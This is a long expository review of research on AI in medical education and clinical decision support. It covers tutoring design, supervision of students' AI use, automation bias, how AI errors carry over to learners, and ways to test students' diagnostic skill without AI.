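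The separation required taking the old rules apart, which took many hours with the people who had written them. The evidence for it is mostly sample dialogues and the reasoning of one teacher's best student. This supports the design but doesn't measure how much anyone learned.

Current language models can follow a student's reasoning in any order, so they avoid GUIDON's most obvious fault. But the lesson of NEOMYCIN still applies. A student who misses a torn aorta may never have learned that a tear causes chest pain, or may have known this but not thought to look for dangerous causes. These failures need different teaching, and a model that responds to either one by explaining aortic tears addresses only the first.

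### The steps of a lesson

A training tool should provide deliberate practice. *Education Research*, a study of AI-generated feedback in neurology teaching, describes this as repeated work on tasks designed by educators, with specific objectives, measurable performance and immediate feedback. Such practice is hard to get on hospital wards because patients do not arrive in a useful order, but software can present cases in one.

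A course on chest pain might start with a textbook heart attack, then move to reflux that resembles one, and then to the 58-year-old woman whose aorta is tearing. Later cases should mix the diagnoses, or students will learn to expect every answer to be the week's topic. They should also include many patients with nothing serious. A language model can draft such cases quickly, but a physician should approve each case, its answer and the reasons for that answer, as physicians did for GUIDON's library.

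The student then questions the patient and writes a ranked differential before the system shows its own. The software has to enforce this order because the step is easy to skip. The student also notes which findings support each diagnosis, which count against it, and which they would expect but haven't found, so that the tutor can work from the student's reasoning rather than a guess.

The tutor should then ask about the reasoning. If the student working on the woman's case has put heart attack first and listed nothing else dangerous, the tutor might ask what finding would change their mind, or what else could kill her today. Both questions are in Beckett's style because they prompt a search without giving away the answer. The tutor should also judge the student's reason separately from the conclusion. GUIDON rejected a sensible reason because it came at the wrong moment, and a system that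 checks only whether the diagnosis matches the answer key will praise lucky guesses. The tutor can allow small detours, since noticing a dead end is part of learning. A good time to interrupt is when the student is about to close the case without examining a dangerous possibility.

The system reveals the diagnosis only after this, using the explanation the physician approved rather than one composed on the spot, because a convincing wrong explanation can do more harm than none. It then immediately gives feedback comparing the two lists. If the student did not know that a tear can cause different blood pressures in the two arms, the tutor supplies the fact and later brings in another case that depends on it. If the student knew but never checked, the next few cases should give them practice in checking, with different diseases.

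The last step is to withdraw help as students improve. Hints become vaguer, then less frequent, and then stop. Students should eventually work through whole cases with no help until they have finished.

### Why help that suits a beginner can hold back an advanced student

The reason for withdrawing help is the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps beginners learn can become useless or even harmful as they gain skill. The psychologists Slava Kalyuga, John Sweller and colleagues, who reviewed the effect in 2003, had seen it in trainee electricians. Beginners learned more from a circuit diagram with explanations written into it, while more experienced trainees did better with the diagram alone.

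Their explanation starts with working memory, which can hold only a few new things at once. A first-year student has no illness script for a torn aorta, so every finding in the woman's case is a separate item, and a worked example shows how the findings fit together. A final-year student already has the script. If the system explains it anyway, the student has to read the explanation and reconcile it with what they know, which takes attention away from the patient.

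The effect is also a reason not to withdraw help too early. Students who have never encountered the diseases will mostly guess when asked for a differential. Complete beginners should therefore study a few worked cases first, then start committing to their own differentials once they know enough to form one. GUIDON was built for students at that later stage, who already knew the vocabulary and broadly what the task involved.

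A student can be advanced in chest pain and a beginner in meningitis, so the tool should estimate the student's skill separately for each topic. It should reduce help when the student does well on new cases, whatever their year of study, and restore some of it if their performance drops. Teachers will have to test how quickly to adjust help in diagnosis, because much of the early research used technical and mathematical tasks.

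### DEFT-AI, a method for supervisors

Many students will use AI on hospital wards, on their own phones, without a planned lesson, so the supervising doctor has to provide the teaching. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2025) proposes a structured conversation for this called DEFT-AI (diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation for AI engagement). It cites a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed a language model's wrong answers to clinical scenarios.

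Suppose a student presents a 45-year-old man with fever, headache and a stiff neck, and says that the most likely cause is viral meningitis. A few minutes earlier, the supervisor noticed the student typing into a phone. *Foundations of AI in Clinical Education* (Chang and Day, 2025) uses a similar scene to train supervisors, in which the supervisor worries that the AI "knows" more than they do. Bacterial meningitis can kill quickly, so the supervisor makes sure that tests and treatment are under way before teaching the student.

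The supervisor begins by diagnosing the student's thinking as well as the patient. The supervisor asks the student to reason aloud and then to describe the exchange with the AI, including the tool and the exact prompt. The supervisor learns that the student typed in the patient's age and three symptoms but left out his daily steroids.

For evidence, the supervisor asks what supports a viral cause, what counts against it, and how the student checked the AI's answer. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees*, a summary of the article, adds a good question about how the suggestion changed the student's approach. This student had been worried about bacteria until the list appeared, and had not checked anything.

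Feedback starts with the student's own account of what went wrong. With some help, they recognize that their prompt was incomplete and that they stopped thinking once they had a plausible list. *Teaching Fellows About AI* (2026), a handout from the American Academy of Allergy, Asthma and Immunology (AAAAI), describes this step as guided reflection on clinical growth and AI literacy, meaning skill in using and judging these systems.

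The supervisor briefly explains that steroids weaken the body's defences, so the differential has to include organisms that rarely cause illness in healthy people. The supervisor and student then rerun the query with the steroids included, leaving out anything that could identify the man, and compare the lists. The AAAAI handout suggests asking the AI to explain its reasoning at this point, which can be useful, though the explanation needs checking too.

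For the recommendation, Chang and Day have the supervisor decide whether the student should keep using AI for such cases, what they should change, and whether someone should watch them do it. This student might agree to write a differential and read the medication chart before opening the chatbot, with the supervisor present for the next three cases. The article also describes two ways of working with AI, which Medical Brief summarises. In "centaur" mode, the clinician gives the AI well-defined, low-risk jobs such as summarising but makes the judgements. In "cyborg" mode, the clinician and the AI build the answer together. Abdulnour and colleagues recommend centaur mode for complex or uncertain cases, which make up most of what a student sees.

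*Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI*, a teaching resource from the University of California, San Francisco, presents the method as a way to supervise the learner's thinking and use of AI together. Its main attractions are that it covers both and that a supervisor who knows little about AI can still ask every question. However, it comes from a review article rather than a trial, so how much it improves students' diagnosing is unknown. It also takes time that supervisors on a busy ward may not have, and it works only if students admit to using AI.

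### Evidence from students who wrote first and saw the AI's version second

*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar, 2026) applied the commit-first rule to clinical notes rather than to a differential diagnosis alone. In May 2025, all 104 first-year students at Yale's medical school examined an actor playing a patient and wrote up the case, including their assessment and plan. An AI scribe, software that turns a recorded consultation into a note, produced its own version, which students could see only after handing in theirs. Forty-seven students volunteered to revise their notes using the AI's version, and fourth-year students scored the original and revised notes without knowing which was which.

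Very little changed. The average score for the assessment section, where students set out their diagnostic thinking, was 79.3 out of 100 before and 78.7 after. The clearest difference was in the score for the "chief complaint", the short statement of why the patient came, which fell from 69.1 to 59.6. The raters required the chief complaint to include the symptom's duration, which the AI scribe had given in only 8 of its 47 notes. Some students seem to have copied the AI's brevity and stopped including the duration, even though 26 of the 47 said that the AI's note left out important things.

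The study can't show whether writing first protected the students' reasoning, as Talwalkar suggests it may have, because no group saw the AI's note first. The students' own notes were already good, which left little room for improvement. Of the 12 weakest students, 9 improved, while 8 of the 12 strongest got worse, but chance alone tends to produce this pattern when people with extreme scores are measured twice. The students could use any resources for the first note, so some may already have used a chatbot. Talwalkar proposes that future studies randomly assign students to see the AI's note before or after writing their own, which would test whether the order matters.

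### Evidence from a year of supervised use

The largest study of supervised use, *AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking* (Xin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), recruited 450 fourth- and fifth-year students on hospital rotations at three Chinese universities and followed them for 12 months. Of these, 372 completed all three questionnaires. Supervised by senior doctors, the students used software that detects abnormalities on scans and a system that suggests differential diagnoses from the patient's record. These were ordinary hospital tools, so the teaching had to come from the supervising doctors.

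Students who reported more involvement with AI at the start tended to report better critical thinking a year later, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier scores. Each additional standard deviation of involvement was associated with critical thinking scores about 0.24 standard deviations higher. The link was stronger in students with more experience of technology and in those who cared more about mastering the subject than about looking competent. Over the year, the average critical thinking score rose from 4.23 to 4.78 on a seven-point scale.

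These findings all rest on self-report. The students rated their agreement with statements such as "I systematically evaluate the evidence before reaching diagnostic conclusions", but they did not have to diagnose a patient. A confident student can agree with that statement and still miss a great deal. The questionnaire on involvement also asked how critically they evaluated the AI's recommendations, so it partly measured the same thing as the critical thinking scale.

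The study also cannot show cause, as Xin and colleagues acknowledge. Conscientious students may both use the tools more and improve faster for other reasons, and a year on the wards should improve anyone's reasoning. Every student had supervision, so the study cannot show whether supervision helped. The results are still evidence against the idea that using AI in training always goes with worse reasoning, at least as students judge it themselves.

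Students' self-judgement is a particular problem here. The commentary *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* discusses this study alongside another that warns of a "plausibility trap", in which convincing misinformation misleads students. A student caught in that trap would feel that their reasoning was improving and report this on a questionnaire.

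## Checking that students can diagnose without the system

To find out whether students have learned to diagnose, a teacher has to switch the system off and give them a new patient. Scores from when the system is running can't show this, because a student who copies the right answer from the screen gets the same mark as one who worked it out. Students' opinions of their own reasoning can't show it either.

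### A trial in which students beat the model

Assisted scores can look impressive. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026), 68 students at a German university diagnosed three written cases of inflammatory disease. Half could use Google and other ordinary resources. The other half first answered using the same resources, then consulted ChatGPT-4o and answered again. The students with the model put the right disease first in 77.5% of their answers, compared with 32.4% for the students without it and 71.6% for the model alone.

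In the last comparison, the students outperformed the model advising them, which people seldom do, but their lead was only six answers out of 102 (34 students with three cases each). All of it came from one case, a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. The model diagnosed her correctly in only 6 of 34 consultations and usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which by definition starts before the age of 16. Of the 34 students, 25 were right before they consulted the model and 18 were right afterwards, so its advice left them worse off even on the case where they beat it. On the other two cases combined, the totals imply that the model was right 67 times out of 68 and the students 61 times.

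Two students asked the model about the age limit for the juvenile disease and then kept their own correct diagnosis, an approach worth teaching.

The comparison with the unaided students also overstates the model's effect. Judging from the trial's figures on confidence, the group with the model had about 46% of its answers right before consulting it, well above the other group's 32.4%. The model therefore added about 31 percentage points, not 45. That is still a large gain, but it is in assisted performance. On the hardest case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model named the disease and none of the others did. Roemer and colleagues never tested those students with the model off, so it is unknown whether they would recognise the disease a month later without ChatGPT.

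### Designing a test of learning

To find out whether an AI tutor for chest pain works, a medical school should assign students at random to the tutor or to a comparison group, since the students who volunteer for a new tool may be the most motivated. The comparison group should spend the same time on the same cases, with a physician's written answers instead of the tutor.

Without that comparison group, the school would credit the tutor with progress that any practice would bring. In *Deliberate practice of diagnostic clinical reasoning*, 121 first- and second-year students worked through 10 or 11 simulated cases with detailed feedback, and their scores for justifying a diagnosis rose by 40%. They had initially scored far lower on justifying a diagnosis than on listing possible diagnoses or picking the right one. In particular, they made too little use of findings that count against a diagnosis.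 A test should therefore mark the reasons as well as the answer.

The main part of the test comes some months later, with the system off, to check whether the skill has lasted, which the Chinese lung scan experiment could not establish. The patients should be new, and some should present differently from those in the course. If the course taught students to recognise a torn aorta by chest pain, the test might include a case that starts with back pain or fainting. It should also include a dangerous disease that the course never covered, to check whether students have learned to search for dangerous causes or have only memorised a few.

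In a second part, the school turns the system on and plants wrong advice in some cases. Students answer each case before and after seeing the advice, so that examiners can count how often students abandon a correct diagnosis. Most of the advice should be right, because students would soon learn to ignore a system that was wrong half the time. This part has to come last, because what students learn from the advice could affect their unaided answers. Examiners should correct the planted errors immediately afterwards.

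Finally, students should state how sure they are of each answer. Confidence is well calibrated when it matches accuracy, so a student who is 80% sure of each of ten diagnoses should get about eight right. *First-year medical students' calibration bias and accuracy across clinical reasoning activities* explains that calibration matters for safety because people who judge themselves well know when to slow down or ask for help, while less skilled people are more likely to overrate themselves.

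Comparing average confidence with average accuracy is not enough, though. A student who is 70% sure of every answer and right 70% of the time looks perfectly calibrated but can't tell which answers to check. Something similar happened in the rheumatology trial. After the students used ChatGPT, their average confidence was close to their average accuracy, but their confidence in a particular answer no longer predicted whether it was right.

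Trainees' confidence can also change when their answer stays the same. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reread mammograms after seeing an AI's output. They changed their classification in only 9.7% of readings but their confidence in 19.2%, usually becoming more confident. No group reread the mammograms without AI, so rereading alone may explain some of these changes.

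### What wrong explanations do to beginners

The "plausibility trap" study mentioned earlier tested students who had very little diagnostic skill of their own. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 students who had not yet started their main hospital rotations to three groups of 37. Each student answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing exam. One group had no help, one saw correct AI-generated explanations, and one saw explanations that the researchers had made convincing but wrong, often by building on true statements. The results below come from a news report on the trial, Solan (2026), in *Study*.

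| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Average confidence (three-point scale) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Share of wrong answers that matched the planted error | 25% | 30% | 70% |

Correct explanations made no significant difference to students' accuracy, while misleading ones cut it by more than half. Both kinds raised their confidence by about the same amount. Students who saw correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but those who saw misleading ones were about equally confident either way, so their confidence couldn't help them decide which answers to check.

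Teng and colleagues conclude that, for such students and such a task, AI's falsehoods do more harm than its correct guidance does good. The low scores make that hard to generalise. Questions of this kind usually have about five options, so guessing would score around 20%, and the students without explanations did no better than that. They had almost no views of their own to defend. It is also odd that correct explanations helped so little, unless the students couldn't follow them. Each student saw either only correct explanations or only wrong ones, whereas a real system mixes the two.

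The balance of benefit and harm differs in other groups. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiography students became 13.0 percentage points more accurate when the AI's feedback was right and 9.6 points less accurate when it was wrong. Experience also seems to help. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which convincing but wrong explanations misled laypeople but not physicians, and resistance grew with time in clinical practice. A school therefore can't assume that its findings for first-year students will hold for final-year students.

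The wording of a planted error also affects how many students accept it. In the trial by Teng and colleagues, 82% of students picked the planted answer on the questions with the most persuasive explanations, and 42% did on questions with less persuasive ones. Examiners who want to compare results from year to year need to keep the explanations equally persuasive, perhaps by trying them on a few students first.

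A pilot with second-year students came closer to ordinary use, because the chatbot was live and students answered first without it. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then a case in a web application. The students ranked their possible diagnoses, consulted the chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. The weakest students gained most. However, low scorers tend to improve on a second attempt anyway, and the pilot had no comparison group that tried again without AI.

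Despite the lecture, one student in seven got worse. The students also rated how much the AI had influenced them, and both those who got worse and those who improved gave higher ratings than those whose accuracy did not change. Hayden and colleagues took this as a sign that students could not reliably tell helpful influence from harmful influence, which would be consistent with automation bias. They may be right, but a student who has just changed a list will naturally report that the chatbot had an influence. Asking students whether each change was an improvement would have tested this interpretation directly.

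### How an AI's errors can outlast the AI

All of these results come from students who still had the advice in front of them or had just read it. Mis-skilling is a worse problem, because students keep making the system's mistakes after they stop using it. If a system regularly ranked a torn aorta too low in women, a student who trained with it might learn to do the same.

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested this with an invented disease. Participants diagnosed it from images of tissue by judging whether dark or light cells were more common, an easy rule that they practised first. Half of them then saw an AI's diagnosis above each of 60 samples. The AI was right on 50 and wrong on the ten samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

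In the second of three experiments, which had 199 participants, people with the AI misjudged 35% of these trap samples, compared with 6% for those without it. Everyone then judged 25 more samples without the AI. People who had used it earlier still misjudged 18% of the trap samples, while the others misjudged 5%. When a sample was exactly half dark and half light, former AI users were also more likely to label it the way the AI had labelled the trap samples.

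An average score would have largely hidden this. Across all the later samples that had a right answer, the former AI users scored about 94% and the others about 98%. A school should therefore find out which cases its system tends to get wrong, include them in the unaided test and score them separately.

In the third experiment, working alone first did not protect people from the AI's mistakes. Participants who began without the AI misjudged 7% of the trap samples, then 37% once it was introduced. Those who began with the AI misjudged 37%, and still misjudged 33% after it was removed. About four in five participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, so noticing errors was not enough to protect them either.

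*Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (Vicente, Matute and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 86 first- and third-year medical students. Those who had used the AI made more errors on the trap samples than the control group, both while using it and afterwards. A separate team found in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* that people who repeatedly used biased AI systems became more biased themselves, across several kinds of task.

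These experiments don't show how long the effect lasts, because participants judged the unaided samples within minutes of using the AI. Vicente and Matute consider whether participants were slow to start looking carefully again, rather than having learned the AI's error. But the error spread to ambiguous samples, and participants improved very little when the AI was turned off in the third experiment, which suggests that they had learned it. Participants also got no feedback during the main task. On a ward, a scan or a supervisor might correct a student's error, although many patients go home without anyone learning whether the diagnosis was right.

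### Whether warnings protect students

The easiest protection is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this in three further experiments with the same kind of task.

In the first experiment, the wording seemed to matter. With the AI on, people who had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong misjudged 13% of the trap samples, compared with 20% for those who had read that 80% were correct and 29% for those who had read nothing about its accuracy. Only the "20% wrong" group differed significantly from the group that had read nothing, and only in the later part of the assisted phase. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make errors reduced mistakes both while the AI was on and after it was turned off.

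The third experiment added people who never had the AI at all.

| Share of trap samples misjudged | First phase (AI on for the first two groups) | Second phase (no AI for anyone) |
|---|---|---|
| Had the AI, with a warning | 32% | 15% |
| Had the AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The warning had almost no effect while the AI was on. Once the AI was off, people who had not read the warning made significantly more errors than people who never had the AI, but people who had read it did not. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning helped. However, the difference between the two AI groups (15% errors with the warning, 24% without) was not significant, so the second experiment is better evidence of a benefit.

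A warning takes only one sentence, so a school may as well give one and state the error rate, not the accuracy, but it should not expect the warning to do much. Virginia Tech Carilion's *The Real Risk* summarises an article in *BMJ Evidence-Based Medicine* that goes further. The article argues that generic warnings fail because the underlying problem is too much trust, and that students need practice in questioning AI output.

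### The never-skilling argument

Never-skilling leaves a student without a skill, unlike mis-skilling, which leaves a wrong habit. In a perspective article in *Nature Medicine* (2026), Nan Liu of Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore and colleagues explain how never-skilling could happen. Cottingham (2026) interviewed Liu and summarises the argument in *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*.

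1. Students learn to diagnose by doing the work themselves. They have to pay attention to the findings, recall what could explain them and solve the problem.
2. When AI supplies the answer, students can skip that work, so their reasoning never develops. Liu's team calls this competency acquisition failure.
3. Students who cannot reason through a case don't know when to trust the AI and when to check it. This is a calibration deficit.
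4. They also stop stepping back to examine their own thinking, and so fail to notice when they are unsure. This is metacognitive erosion.
5. They therefore graduate unable to diagnose without the system or to catch its mistakes, and their assisted scores give no sign of it.

The first step has the most support. The practice study with 121 students is consistent with it, but had no comparison group. The third and fourth steps fit the results of Teng and colleagues, in which misled students were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The second step is the weakest, because students who have AI don't always skip the work. In the lung scan experiment, students did better without AI after practising with it than after practising alone.

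The main objection is that the necessary research "hasn't actually been done yet", as Laurah Turner, who leads work on AI at the University of Cincinnati's medical school, told Cottingham. People often cite a study of endoscopists who found slightly fewer growths after a period of working with AI, and another of radiology residents whose error rates improved with it, but Turner notes that the two studies used different people, designs and specialties. Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez also caution against treating survey figures on how often students use AI, or how much they like it, as evidence of dependence or poor reasoning. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes a similar fear in the 1960s, that calculators would destroy children's mathematics, and notes that education adapted.

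Few studies test students unaided after months of using AI, so we can conclude little from the lack of evidence on never-skilling. If nobody tests for it, several classes would graduate before the harm appeared in patients. The calculator comparison is also imperfect, because a calculator takes over arithmetic, while these systems move into judgement, interpretation and communication, which are central to a doctor's expertise.

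The reply justifies precautions but doesn't settle how strict they should be. Liu would have students prove they can reason independently before they use AI as a clinical tool, then practise finding its errors, and only later learn to work with it. *Flight rules for clinical AI* similarly suggests restricting access in clinical care until students have basic competence. Turner's college instead uses AI exercises from the first year. In Turner's view, students lose skill when AI replaces effort but may gain it when AI demands effort, so the two sides disagree more about timing than about what students should do.

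Timing alone is unlikely to be enough. In the experiment with tissue samples, people who had just shown that they could do the task alone still followed the AI when it was wrong. Greengrass also notes that skill varies from topic to topic, even among experienced clinicians. A single examination therefore can't certify someone as ready to use AI for everything.

### What result would settle it

A convincing study would randomly assign students to one of three rules for practice cases during a year of clinical training: using AI freely, using it only after writing a differential diagnosis, or not using it. All three groups would have the same teaching time and cases. Six months after the year ended, the students would diagnose new patients without AI, and examiners who didn't know which group each student had been in would mark the answers.

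The never-skilling argument would gain strong support if the free-use group did clearly worse and stayed behind after a few weeks of unaided practice. The practice period matters because students who catch up quickly were only out of practice or late in learning. If the students who wrote first did as well as those without AI, the problem would be how students use AI, not the AI itself. If all three groups scored about the same, the argument would fail for that kind of use.

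The researchers should decide in advance how large a difference still counts as "about the same". Suppose they decide that a loss of five percentage points would matter. If students' scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, then with 250 students in each group the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 2 points (1.96 × 12 × √(2/250)). That is precise enough to detect a five-point loss or rule one out. The study would probably need several medical schools, and more students if it assigned whole classes to groups instead of individuals.

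Enforcing the rules would be the hardest part. Students have chatbots on their phones, and students told not to use AI may use it anyway, which would shrink the measured difference between the groups. The researchers would need to record what students actually used. They might also have to start soon, while they can still find students willing to go a year without AI.

### What examiners can do now

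Medical schools don't have to wait for that study to find out whether their own students can diagnose unaided. They need supervised examinations without AI, because an essay or case report written at home no longer shows what a student can do alone. The AAMC describes guidance for students to use their brains first and check AI second, and an examination without AI gives them a reason to follow it.

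A good format is a station where the student questions an actor playing the patient, writes a ranked differential and defends it to an examiner. The examiner can then add a new finding, such as a weak pulse in one arm, and ask how it changes the differential. This separates students who can reason from those who have memorised polished answers. These stations take a lot of staff time, so schools could combine a few of them with a longer set of short written cases, which cover more diseases.

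Students will work with AI once they qualify, so schools should also test how well they do this, in a separate examination with its own mark. *From authoring to editing* proposes that students review an AI-written note after a simulated consultation and find its factual errors, omissions and inventions. The same approach works for a differential diagnosis that omits a dangerous disease. A high mark here should not make up for a fail in the unaided examination, because students could then pass by relying on the system.

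*Flight rules for clinical AI* calls for monitoring skills over time, which schools could do with short unaided tests every few months. A single examination at the end of the course comes too late to help students who fail it. Schools should report results by topic, so that a student who falls behind on one can go back to practising those cases without AI while still using it for others. Schools that start the tests before introducing a new system would also have baseline scores, which few could obtain later.

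## Measuring how often clinicians follow wrong advice

Clinicians use a decision aid while they work, so a hospital considering one needs to know what its clinicians do when the advice is wrong. Their average accuracy with the system doesn't measure this, because it combines results for patients the advice helped and patients it harmed.

### Errors of commission and errors of omission

An error of commission means following wrong advice. Suppose the emergency doctor is about to order a scan of the aorta because the woman with chest pain has a weaker pulse in one arm. The system then lists acid reflux first, with a fluent explanation, and the doctor sends her home despite the evidence from her pulse.

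A clinician makes an error of omission when they miss a finding because the system missed it. Suppose a detector checks a patient's chest X-ray and raises no alert. The doctor then only glances at the image and overlooks a widened aorta they would have noticed without the detector. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating decision aids, calls this "AI Omission Trust", a term that also covers reassurance from a low risk score.

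Omissions are harder to study because there is no advice on the screen to accept or reject. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, measured them by having ten British breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the same 60 mammograms twice, first without AI and six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas. The system failed to mark 14 cancers in the set, and on these the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when they used the AI.

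The system's false alarms did no comparable damage. On 14 mammograms without cancer that the system had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the researchers' suggestion that readers may dismiss false alarms, and that makers should therefore focus on reducing missed cancers.

Everyone read without the AI first, so the fall in sensitivity and rise in specificity could also have occurred because readers became less willing to call women back the second time. Eye-tracking offers some support for the researchers' view, since readers' eyes settled on fewer points per second when the AI had missed a cancer, but the difference was small (0.44 against 0.47). A group that read the cases twice without AI would have been more informative.

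### Two rates and a net effect

Suppose that, out of every 1,000 patients, a system leads doctors to the right diagnosis for 60 they would have misdiagnosed and to a wrong diagnosis for 20 they would have diagnosed correctly. Accuracy rises by four percentage points, but those 20 patients would have been better off without the system.

An average score that hardly changes is just as hard to interpret. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked it poor questions or dismissed its correct suggestions, but the trial didn't measure which.

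To separate these possibilities, researchers record each clinician's answer before and after the advice and calculate three figures:

- **Uptake of correct advice** = cases where the clinician switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where the clinician was wrong at first and the system was right.
- **Resistance to wrong advice** = cases where the clinician kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the clinician was right at first and the system was wrong.
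- **Net effect** = (cases corrected − cases spoiled) ÷ all cases.

In a corrected case, the clinician changes a wrong answer to a right one, and in a spoiled case, a right answer to a wrong one. Ideally, uptake and resistance would both be 100%. A clinician who copies everything the system suggests has 100% uptake and no resistance, while one who ignores it has no uptake and 100% resistance. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, traces the interest in spoiled cases to a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, who called them "negative consultations".

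### What 736 decisions by skin doctors showed

The clearest example is an August 2026 experiment by Chanda, Wies and colleagues, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a language model that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and shows the passages behind its answer. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw CORA's choice and its passages, judged whether each passage supported that choice, and then kept or changed their own answer.

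| | Right after seeing CORA | Wrong after seeing CORA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 498 | 23 | 521 |
| Wrong at first | 110 | 105 | 215 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

The physicians were right in 521 of 736 decisions on their own (70.8%) and in 608 with CORA (82.6%), a net gain of 11.8 percentage points. With CORA, they corrected 110 wrong decisions and changed 23 right ones to wrong, about one for every five corrected. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

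CORA was right in 171 of the decisions that physicians had first got wrong, and they switched to its answer in 110 of them (an uptake of 64.3%). It was wrong in 48 of the decisions that they had first got right, and they kept their answer in 31 of them (a resistance of 64.6%). Wrong advice led them to change the other 17 to wrong answers. Physicians also changed six other right answers to wrong ones. The counts imply that CORA had given the right answer in those six cases, so slips or second thoughts are a likelier cause than bad advice.

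The counts also imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of decisions. On these questions, physicians who copied it every time would therefore have done better than the 82.6% they achieved, which suggests that a doctor's judgement does not always add safety. But their resistance would have been zero, and CORA would have replaced their judgement, leaving nobody to catch the one answer in eight that was wrong. The average also gives every question equal weight, although missing a melanoma is far worse than confusing two kinds of rosacea.

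The experiment had no group that answered twice without CORA, so some of the improvement may come from a second look. CORA also ran on a model that wasn't especially strong, Llama-4 Scout, which the researchers chose because a hospital could run it on its own computers. With GPT-5, CORA answered 93.0% of a larger set of questions correctly. A better model gives physicians wrong advice less often, but it could also make them less watchful.

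### When a citation seems to support the wrong answer

Citations are supposed to let a doctor check the advice. In this experiment, resistance depended heavily on how the physicians judged them.

| | No passage judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Uptake of correct advice | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Resistance to wrong advice | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

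When physicians thought a passage supported CORA's answer, they switched from a wrong answer to CORA's right one 77% of the time, and from a right answer to CORA's wrong one 65% of the time. Chanda and colleagues suggest that physicians did not reliably notice when a passage was about the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence needed to settle the question.

The fall in resistance comes from comparing groups of only 25 and 23 decisions, so a single decision changes either percentage by about four points. The 95% confidence intervals, 79% to 100% and 17% to 53%, don't overlap. Chance therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but the size of that difference is very uncertain.

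The cause is uncertain too. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already persuaded by the answer may have been more likely to think the passages supported it. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign good, irrelevant or no citations to both right and wrong answers. The next section covers how a hospital should display citations.

These rates can make a useful system harmful when the doctors are more accurate than it is. Suppose senior doctors are right 90% of the time, the system is right 85% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, the system could correct the doctors in 85 and mislead them in 135. With CORA's overall rates, the doctors would correct their answer in about 55 cases and switch from a right answer to a wrong one in about 48, a net gain in accuracy of less than one percentage point. With the rates for apparently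 supportive citations, those figures would be about 65 and 88, so the doctors would be less accurate than without the system.

### A trial of doctors trained in AI literacy

A randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, tested 44 doctors who had been trained to question AI in a 20-hour AI literacy course. Each doctor received six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, at any time. One group received suggestions without errors. For the other group, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

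The doctors who received the flawed suggestions had significantly lower diagnostic reasoning scores. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The overall scores therefore include doctors who never looked at the advice. They also include three cases in which the advice was sound, so they probably understate how much a wrong suggestion lowers the score of a doctor who reads it.

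But the trial compared flawed advice with good advice, so part of the gap could be help that the flawed-advice group missed, rather than harm to what they would have done alone. Sánchez also points out that the trial included no untrained doctors. Training did not make these doctors immune to flawed advice, but it may still have helped them, much as the simple warnings in the tissue experiments seemed to help a little.

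### Earlier experiments on experience and biased advice

Before language models, most of this research used images. In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues told 27 radiologists that a new AI system would suggest a BI-RADS category for each mammogram. BI-RADS is the standard scale for breast images and helps determine what happens to the patient next. There was no real system. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

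| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

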